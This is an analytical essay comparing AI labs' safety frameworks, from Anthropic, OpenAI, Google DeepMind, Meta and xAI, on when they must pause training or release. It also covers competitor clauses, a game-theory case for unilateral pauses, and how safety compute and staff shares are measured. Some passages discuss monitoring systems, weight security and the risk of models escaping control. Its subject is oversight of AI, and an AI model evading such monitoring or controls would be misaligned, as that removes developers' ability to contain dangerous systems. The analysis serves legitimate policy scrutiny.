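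In the first situation, a rival's progress could end the delay even if Anthropic's model were no safer than before. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In November, it said it had reached the AI research threshold. That may meet half of the requirements for the first situation, since the company based its judgement partly on models it expected to build. It would still need clear evidence about its competitors before the policy required a delay.

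In all other circumstances, Anthropic decides for itself whether to pause. The appendix to version 3.0 did not mention such voluntary pauses. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it could also refrain from training or deploying models in other cases, and "would strongly consider pausing" to make them safer. When it announced the change, Anthropic wrote that it and its staff "remain free to take measures such as pausing" even where the policy does not require it, and that this had also been true under version 3.0.

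Any company is free to pause, and the new sentence sets no trigger for doing so, does not specify which stage would stop, and gives no test for starting again. It may still help an employee who wants to argue for a pause, because colleagues cannot reply that the policy has already settled the matter. Axios reported that in August, after OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. Version 3.4 leaves that judgement to Anthropic, and METR's October review gave reasons to doubt some of the evidence for it.

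The policy still makes firm promises about safeguards, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections. But version 3.4 has no equivalent of the old section on what Anthropic must withdraw, delete or stop if the protections fall short.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

When a model reaches the High capability level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to hold back deployment until the safeguards are sufficient. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also hold back large-scale use by its own staff. Training can continue with suitable security controls.

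At the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" in all three areas until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2023 version allowed OpenAI to keep developing a model if safeguards brought its score below critical. The 2025 version is stricter in one respect, because no safeguard can lift the halt until OpenAI has defined the missing standard.

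Taken literally, the instruction to halt development ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, which it could do by writing a document. A separate rule closes most of that gap by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The instruction also doesn't define "development", so it is unclear whether engineers could train a model further during a halt if that were needed to make it safer, or whether they would also have to stop work on another model built with the same methods.

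The trigger for a halt is also uncertain. The instruction to halt applies to models that reach Critical. For models "forecasted to reach" Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but not a halt. If OpenAI suspects that a model is Critical but has not confirmed it, whether training stops could depend on which rule it applies. The Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation and aims for measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours suspending a few workloads over stopping a run.

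OpenAI's most exact rule about pausing is in the blog post of 18 August 2026, not in the framework. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule doesn't depend on anyone deciding that the model has crossed a capability threshold. However, it deals with a single suspicious event, so a model could be far too dangerous to train and never trigger it.

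### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, from May 2024, that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development or introduce additional protocols, such as more precise tests. The September 2025 version is stricter about releases. When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, Google DeepMind may release it only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case. Large-scale internal use needs a similar review when a model reaches a critical capability level for AI research. The company decides whether to continue training by judging whether the risk is acceptable.

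Under Meta's February 2025 framework, if a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios it lists, Meta will not release the model until safeguards have lowered the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta will stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. The threshold for stopping is very high because the model must make possible something that would otherwise be impossible.

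xAI's August 2025 framework uses its test scores as conditions for deployment, so a model that fails them should not go out. The company also describes temporarily shutting down a system if letting it run would make a catastrophe much more likely. That is an emergency measure for a system already in operation, and the scores do not trigger a halt in training.

| Framework | Trigger | What stops | Wording | What ends the pause |
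|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2: release | Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold that requires the Deployment Standard | Release, unless interim measures are good enough | Binding | ASL-3 safeguards are ready, and the model needs nothing stronger |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2: training | A model in pretraining matches one that requires the Security Standard | Training | Binding ("will pause") | The Security Standard is in place and sufficient |
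| Anthropic, RSP 3.4: appendix on competitors | A highly capable model, plus evidence about competitors | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Binding ("will delay") | A strong safety argument or the loss of the lead in one case, parity with competitors' safety in the other |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4: all other cases | Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic chooses | Permissive ("would strongly consider") | No test given |
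| OpenAI: High | A model reaches High | Release, and in cybersecurity also large-scale internal use | Binding | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI: Critical | A model reaches Critical | Further development | Binding ("halt") | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and safeguards are sufficient during development |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Release, and for AI research also large-scale internal use | Binding for deployment, left to judgement for training | A governance body accepts the safety case |
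| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help with a catastrophic scenario, or uniquely enabling one | Release in the first case, development in the second | Binding | Safeguards lower the risk enough |
| xAI, August 2025 | A model fails the required test scores | Release | Condition for deployment | The model meets the scores |

### An example with safeguards three months from ready

Suppose a company is partway through RL training of a new model. On 1 March, its testers report that the model has found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several well-defended systems without human help. They cannot yet tell whether it could do the same to many such systems, which would put it over the highest cybersecurity threshold in the industry. The engineers need until 1 June to finish misuse filters, stronger security for the weights and better isolation of the training environment.

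RSP 2.2 did not require a pause in this case, because its detailed rules on pausing all depended on a threshold and it had none for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it would keep assessing cyber operations by consulting experts and testing models, and would consider limiting access or releasing models in phases. It could run the tests after release. Training could therefore continue throughout the spring, and the company could release the model in April. A critic might still point to the policy's opening promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

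If the same doubt were about biological weapons instead, Anthropic would have to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. If only the misuse filters were missing, training could continue, and the company might still release the model in March and have a weaker one answer questions about biology. If the security for the weights was missing, Anthropic could not train a model this capable until June, unless it finished the security work sooner. Enforcing this rule would be complicated, because Anthropic planned to do it by monitoring models in pretraining, and this one has already moved on to RL.

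Under OpenAI's framework, the release waits until June. Large-scale internal use waits too, because the cybersecurity safeguards for High are not ready either. If OpenAI decides that the model has reached Critical, development must also halt on 1 March. Even if OpenAI writes a Critical standard by the end of that month, it would still need sufficient safeguards before development could resume, which on a strict reading means June. But small experiments in an isolated environment could restart in April if the Safety Advisory Group decided they were already safe enough.

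OpenAI faced a similar case with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and listed further steps intended to make "further development of this model" safe and secure. Development therefore continued in part. The post quotes the framework's definition of Critical but does not mention the instruction to halt.

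This could be consistent with the framework in two ways. OpenAI could treat Astra as a model forecast to reach Critical, which would require extra safeguards but no halt. Or it could count the new security requirements as the missing Critical standard, so workloads that met them could proceed. The first reading fits the text better, because OpenAI had said only that it could not rule Critical out. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the company's usual practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It would also let a company avoid a halt for as long as its tests remained inconclusive, which may be a long time for a model that is hard to evaluate.

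Google DeepMind would also delay the release until June, or until its governance body accepted a safety case. It could continue training in March if it judged the risk acceptable. Its decision would probably depend on whether the missing security measures could prevent the model from being stolen or escaping, since filters for outside users do little during training.

The three frameworks therefore differ most over the RL run itself. OpenAI has to halt it if the model is Critical, and Google DeepMind has to make a judgement. Anthropic could choose to stop, but neither RSP 2.2 nor the current RSP would require it to because of a model's hacking ability, as neither has a cybersecurity threshold.

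### Whether the frameworks "require a pause"

Many readers take the frameworks as promises to stop building a model when it becomes too dangerous. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development once a model reached Critical, which is a fair summary of the instruction to halt. The article also reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but OpenAI had said only that it might be. The two-week pause in RL training was not necessarily the halt the framework calls for. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research, and some Astra training continued under the new controls.

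The frameworks generally require labs to withhold a dangerous model from release until its safeguards are good enough, but they require labs to stop training in far fewer cases. OpenAI must withhold a model at High, Google DeepMind at a critical capability level for misuse, and Meta at its lower threshold. OpenAI must halt development at Critical, and Meta must do so when a model uniquely enables a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent. Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic had to pause training if it could not secure the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, but it now has such a duty only if the conditions about competitors hold.

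Anthropic announced its first RSP on the forum LessWrong in a 2023 post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In a later review in the comments, one reader argued that Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly, because it did not strictly require pausing and Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. The claim that it did not strictly require pausing is too strong for version 2.2, which says "we will pause training", wording about as strict as a voluntary policy can be. But the critique was right that the promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could often use interim measures instead of restricting a model, and it could amend the policy, as it did in February 2026.

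Anthropic contributed to the misunderstanding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the rewrite, concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, and would pause unilaterally under some conditions. The post holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him in those terms more than a dozen times when he asked whether the company had broken an earlier promise.

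## Whether a company should pause when its rivals do not

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause largely because it expected that other developers would not pause. OpenAI had allowed for the same possibility ten months earlier by adding a competitor clause, which makes a company's safety duties depend on what its rivals do. Such a clause can loosen those duties when rivals are careless or tighten them when rivals are careful.

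### How the competitor clauses work

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a rumour about a rival's unreleased model is not enough. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that one area. A rival's careless biology model would not justify weaker safeguards for cybersecurity. OpenAI must also meet three conditions:

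- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. It stops two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it lets the least careful developer determine the minimum level of safety, because it is easy to be safer than a company with almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk may also become easier to meet as rivals become less careful, since an additional dangerous model adds less risk when others already exist.

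OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group can consider rivals' models in its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Anthropic's old promise was also conditional from the start. The exception was in a footnote, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In the first RSP, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate.

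Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under RSP 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Besides the two situations in which Anthropic must delay, its Appendix A covers a competitor adopting a significantly better safeguard. If Anthropic could match that safeguard at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so, but it does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

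### An example with a two-month lead, and with none

Suppose that on 1 March Anthropic has a model that may have crossed its AI research threshold, but the safeguards will not be ready until 1 June. Its closest rival will have a similar model on 1 May.

Anthropic must first decide whether the model is "highly capable". If it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, RSP 2.2 required it to act as though the model had. Under RSP 3.0, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is, so Anthropic might have no duty to delay a model it is unsure about. It would still have that duty if it expected to develop a highly capable model imminently and the evidence about competitors was clear.

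If Anthropic concludes that the model qualifies, it must ask whether there is clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have such a model. The policy does not say whether two months counts as soon. If it does, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Otherwise, Anthropic must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead", which the policy also does not define. The lead shrinks as Anthropic waits, so if Anthropic considers a lead of less than a month insignificant, the duty ends around 1 April. On the most demanding reading, it ends on 1 May. Anthropic could therefore go ahead one or two months before the safeguards were ready.

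If Anthropic has no lead, whether it must delay depends on how careful its competitors are. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good, which here probably means until June. If even one competitor cannot show this, or Anthropic cannot tell, the appendix requires no delay.

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, would normally require it to wait until its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could shorten the wait in response to a careless rival only if it confirmed the facts and announced the change.

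A two-month lead is realistic. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and lead Chinese competitors by six to twelve months at best, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Appendix A would therefore rarely require Anthropic to wait for safeguards that were six months away.

### Whether a lone pause slows the field

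Anthropic defends dropping the promise with four claims: a lone pause does not slow the field, the least careful developer then sets the pace, the company that pauses loses its influence and its safety research, and the thresholds were too vague to trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing for himself rather than the company. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He helped METR develop the idea for these policies in 2023, and METR's first post on them already suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

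In June 2026 Anthropic argued that one lab pausing alone would change who led the field without starting the wider deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told Time magazine much the same about unilateral commitments, according to PC Gamer. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit.

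But a pause could also persuade others to act. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted companies and governments to tackle the problem together. They doubt that a risk report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable and then justified a release anyway. A pause is persuasive because a company that gives up months of progress is harder to accuse of marketing than one that only publishes a warning.

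Karnofsky replies that a lone pause would signal danger too early, in the long period when a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet show that it is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. He expects that a company pausing in that period would appear to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks a company that is winning can propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out. He accepts that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but does not think anyone can specify them well enough to promise one in advance.

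On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic without waiting for other companies, and Altman said shortly afterwards that OpenAI would follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A leading company can therefore sometimes prompt a rival to make the same commitment within a day. But this is weak evidence about a pause, because a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by stopping a training run.

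Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their training for a matter of weeks. Neither framework clearly required this, so his prediction may still be right. But the delays show that a company can stop some work before its rivals do and remain a serious competitor. Anthropic's delay did not appear to put investors off either. Profile reports that its shares were up 11% by early afternoon on the day it announced the delay, although many other things could have affected a single day's trading.

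### A payoff table for two companies

Game theory helps distinguish cases where a company should pause alone from cases where it should pause only if its rival does. Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced and neither has finished its safeguards. The invented scores below combine each company's commercial position with its view of how likely the world is to avoid a catastrophe, and higher scores are better.

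| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A continues** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue, and a higher score means a better outcome. Whatever B does, A scores one point more by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and score 1, although each would score 3 if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise by one company to pause does not solve it, because the other still gains by continuing. They need an agreement that both can verify, or a law that binds them both.

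A should pause alone if its own model is dangerous enough. Suppose the extra danger lowers A's score by two points whenever it continues. Continuing now gives A 2 if B pauses and −1 if B continues, while pausing still gives it 3 and 0. Pausing is better in both cases, and would be for any reduction of more than one point. This supports the simplest objection to Anthropic's argument, which is that a company that believes its own model could cause a catastrophe may have enough reason to stop without knowing what its rivals will do.

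A might also pause first in the hope that B will follow. If B would otherwise continue, A scores 1 by racing. If A pauses and B follows with probability *q*, A's expected score is 3*q*, so A should pause if *q* is greater than one in three. But A may be able to resume after a few weeks if B does not follow. If A then scores 0.8, only 0.2 less than by racing from the start, it should pause if 3*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) is greater than 1, which is true when *q* is above one in eleven. A short, reversible pause is therefore a much better gamble than an open-ended one. It also gives B a reason to follow, since B knows that A will otherwise resume.

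Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry in early 2026, because he thinks some companies would rather race than have everyone pause. In the table, B would then score, say, 2 if both companies raced and 1 if both paused. B would turn down even a perfectly verified agreement, and only outside pressure or a law could make it pause.

He did not name these companies, and some of the most prominent developers now appear more willing to slow down. After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. OpenAI representatives said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic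 and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). If these companies meant what they said, the original table fits them better than Karnofsky's version, and a joint pause could benefit all of them. But it is easy to agree in public, Chinese developers had not joined in, and The Business Times notes that antitrust enforcers might not allow competitors to coordinate their pace.

### Whether the least careful developer sets the pace

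RSP 3.0 considers the risk from the whole industry rather than from Anthropic alone. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Suppose a careless rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, Anthropic's unfinished model has a 5% chance, and the two risks are independent. If both models are in use, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5%. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 10%. In this example, the argument that a pause makes the world less safe holds only if pausing raises the risk from the rival's model above 14.5%.

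That could happen if Anthropic's presence makes the rival much more careful, for example because the rival copies its safeguards or competes with it for staff who care about safety. But a rival might also slow down once Anthropic is no longer close behind, and Amodei concedes that a safety-minded company in the lead speeds up the field. RSP 3.0 gives no estimate of either effect. The argument may be right, but it depends on a comparison that Anthropic has not made in public.

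Some commenters on Karnofsky's post also objected to dividing developers into careful and careless ones. One argued that caution depends on what a company does, so a careful developer that moves as fast as a reckless one is no longer careful. The same commenter feared that if no company had to prove its models were safe, releasing them without proof would become standard practice. Another recalled that the first RSP had rejected the excuse that other companies' models were also dangerous.

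Defenders of the policy answered that Anthropic now says openly what the whole industry should do, and must report where it falls short itself. The critic thought this would persuade few people, and compared it to preaching veganism without being a vegan. Still, when a company describes its own practice as inadequate, lawmakers can use that admission even if its rivals ignore it.

### What a company loses by pausing

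Anthropic also claims that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public if they fell behind. Whether a pause would have this effect depends heavily on how long it lasts.

Anthropic's old promise could have led to a very long pause. Karnofsky says people generally understood the highest thresholds to require security against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says its strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A company that stopped for years would probably lose most of its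 customers and many of its researchers, and its safety team would be studying obsolete models.

During a pause of a few weeks or months, by contrast, the company keeps its staff, revenue and existing models, and can use the chips for safety work. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to three months, for instance, which would have avoided the worst of these losses. Neither RSP 2.2 nor RSP 3.0 includes such a limited promise. Williams and Freund suggest other unconditional commitments that would have burdened the company relatively little, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

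Influence only helps if the company uses it. One commenter asked what good influence was if Anthropic treated the race as inevitable. Another pointed to the money that the company's leaders stood to make from a stock market listing. Williams and Freund made a related criticism in March, arguing that if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for.

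Anthropic's public position is now closer to what they asked for. Amodei has called for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. In November he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. If true, this undermines the case for staying at the frontier, because the company would be using some of its influence against the kind of rules it says the industry needs.

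### Vague thresholds, and who judges the lead

Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to conclude that models had not crossed a capability threshold or that safeguards were on track. The alternative was for Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would do the public little good. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow.

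A commenter drew the opposite lesson from this account, arguing that if commercial pressure can distort a company's judgement about danger, there is reason to doubt whether it can govern itself, and removing the pause leaves it free to release a dangerous model. The commenter added that a company should be more careful when nobody can measure the risk well. Karnofsky answered that he was describing psychological pressure rather than pressure from executives, and that feeling it did not mean the company's governance had failed.

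There is some evidence that Anthropic finds it easier to report bad news under the new policy. It might have hesitated to tell investors in November that it had reached the AI research threshold if doing so had triggered a pause. But METR thought Anthropic's models might have reached the threshold by July, so removing the pause requirement did not necessarily make the company quick to recognise that they had.

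The new competitor clauses have the same weakness as the old thresholds. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, whether the evidence about competitors is clear and whether its lead is significant, and Appendix A gives no outsider a role in these decisions. The necessary facts may also be secret, because a rival may use its best model only internally. A company that wants to continue has an incentive to conclude that others are close behind.

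Karnofsky concedes much of this. He sees the clauses as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem, and thinks both their benefits and their downsides are fairly small. He opposed a stricter rule requiring Anthropic to pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were doing something specific. Since such evidence is hard to get, he feared that the rule could leave the company with a very burdensome duty that nobody thought was useful.

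### The cost of withdrawing the promise

The old promise was close to having a real effect when Anthropic withdrew it. By Karnofsky's account, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone once it reached the highest AI research threshold. Williams and Freund note that RSP 3.0 took its own AI research threshold from Anthropic's earlier definition of that one. Anthropic declared that it had reached the revised version of this threshold less than nine months after dropping the promise.

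Some critics had relied on the promise and felt deceived. One compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whose earlier comments the critic had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining what the policy said at the time. He added that such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Karnofsky accepted that the complaints were probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of a promise.

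Another commenter argued that a commitment is useful because it holds even when keeping it looks like a mistake. He compared the old RSP to a nuclear power's promise to retaliate, which can prevent an attack only if the other side believes it. But retaliation punishes the attacker, while a pause gives the rival an advantage, so even a completely credible promise to pause would not deter others from racing. The promise could still reassure employees and the public, whose trust Anthropic risked by withdrawing it.

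Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and followed through, kept it and used the exit when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last because they doubt that Anthropic would have paused and think it is better to admit that. Karnofsky adds that using the exit at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, noting that he had been pushing for this revision for a year.

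But they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing comparable risk reports. OpenAI, at least, tightened its requirements in August, though the breach of Hugging Face explains that better than anything in Anthropic's policy does.

The effect on lawmakers is also uncertain. Karnofsky thought they might conclude that companies' safety recommendations were empty talk, or that they could not leave safety to the companies, and he considered both conclusions largely true. One critic said the episode proved that conditional commitments had failed as a strategy, and wanted campaigners to push for measures that slow AI development immediately, such as liability for harm or limits on new data centres. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political support for slowing down immediately, while the practice of testing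 for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards had changed how companies behave.

Anthropic's loss of trust became very public on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also says the company used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Mint connects this charge to the removal of the pause promise in February. "Quietly" is unfair to that change, since Anthropic announced it in a public post and Karnofsky defended it at length.

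The statement's signatories include Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development known online as Beff Jezos. They would probably disagree about whether any company should pause, and the statement does not ask Anthropic to do so. It is therefore poor evidence about whether a company should pause alone, but it shows that people with very different views of AI no longer accept Anthropic's description of itself as the careful company in the race.

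## How much compute, staff and money is promised to safety

A company that finishes its safeguards before its models need them doesn't have to choose between pausing and taking the risk. Whether it finishes in time depends partly on how many chips and people it gave to the work a year earlier. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set rules for which models the companies may release, but none of the frameworks sets the share of compute, staff, money or time that goes to safety.

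The frameworks regulate results, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its release, rather than resources. Anthropic's duty to publish safety goals comes closest to a rule about resources, but it doesn't set a budget for those goals. Williams and Freund suggested minimum staffing, which would have gone further.

### Four units that give different answers

A company's safety share is the fraction of its compute, staff, money or working time that goes to safety. The compute share covers the chip-hours that safety projects use, and the staff share covers employees whose main job is safety. The money share covers spending on those chips and employees. The time share covers all hours spent on safety work, including hours worked by employees whose main job is something else.

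Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on 1,000 researchers and engineers, and $9 billion on research compute. Of the staff, 150 work full time on safety, and their projects use 6% of the compute. The safety share is 15% of staff but 6.9% of spending ($150 million for salaries and $540 million for compute). If the other 850 people each spend a tenth of their week on safety reviews, that adds the equivalent of 85 full-time staff and raises the safety share of working time to 23.5%. The lab's safety share could therefore be truthfully reported as 6% if measured by compute or 23.5% if measured by working time.

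A lab's safety share also depends on whether it is measured against all the lab's compute or only its research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a public disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute, other research 4%, serving customers 19% and safeguard classifiers 4%, with most of the rest idle. If the other research is all safety work, the safety share is 4% of total compute but about 6% of research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety too raises the share of total compute to 8%.

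Safety's share of compute can also change when the amount of safety work does not. If a lab is using 100 research chips, 6 of them for safety, and a training run on 50 of the others ends, safety's share of the chips still in use doubles to 12%.

### Which work counts as safety

The measured share of compute, staff or money that goes to safety depends on what the company counts as safety work. A useful test is whether the company would do the same work on the same scale if it cared only about sales.

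Most training from human feedback shouldn't count as safety work, because a company would do it anyway to make its chatbot pleasant and useful. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they prefer. OpenAI has described it as one of its techniques for aligning AI, and it can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. But only the part that deals with severe harm, such as training a model to refuse questions about weapons, clearly belongs in the safety share.

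Security is harder to classify, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets both a dangerous tool and a trade secret. Any company would protect the secret from ordinary criminals. Few would slow their own research to stop a leading state from stealing the weights unless they feared what the model could do, so the extra resources for that protection should count as safety. Security engineers need few chips, so counting their work as safety changes safety's share of staff much more than its share of compute.

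Tests for dangerous capabilities are easier to count as safety work, because customers do not pay a company to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. But what testers learn from drawing out a model's hacking ability might also help build a better coding agent.

Monitoring serves both purposes too. A monitor that stops an AI agent from breaking into another system may also stop it from deleting a customer's files. Security measures can also have side benefits. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it began signing internal model outputs to guard against tampering, and that the signing caught a rare, harmless fault in its systems.

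Whether a company counts monitoring as safety work can greatly change its safety share of compute. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it monitors, so it makes up about a sixth of the new total for that work (20 ÷ 120) (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If OpenAI counted all of the extra compute as safety, its safety share could rise sharply without any new safety experiments. Larsen and Dean list safeguard classifiers separately from research, which seems right, because running a safeguard is different from learning how to build a better one.

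If anything depended on the share of resources a company devotes to safety, the company would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of capabilities work meant to withstand this. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than let a project that speeds up AI progress pass as something else. They also suggest not worrying about how to classify work that needs very little compute. They acknowledge that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but then there would be no safety share to measure, and a company could not shift its compute towards safety.

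Anthropic uses a similarly cautious rule in its own figures. If compute advances safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counts it as capabilities work. This makes it harder to inflate safety's share, although someone still has to judge what "equally" means.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote a share of its resources to safety on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that aimed to solve this problem within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

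The phrase "secured to date" limits OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. A fast-growing company may soon have many times that much, which would make the promised compute a much smaller share of its total.

Let C be the compute OpenAI had secured at the time, measured as one year's supply. A fifth of C, spread evenly over four years, is 0.05C a year. Suppose OpenAI's total starts at C and triples every year, so it uses 40C over the four years (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). The table shows what the promise would then mean under four interpretations.

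| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of C, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C (0.5% of all compute) |
| A fifth of C, with 1% of C in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2C (0.5%) |
| A fifth of C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C (2%) |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C (20%) |

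Safety would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous interpretation as under the least generous. If OpenAI had waited until the fourth year to provide the whole 0.2C, it could have kept its promise with less than three days of that year's compute. But the delay would have lost most of the benefit, because the team needed early results to guide its later work.

The team itself did not know which interpretation applied. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, and that it could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute coming at the end.

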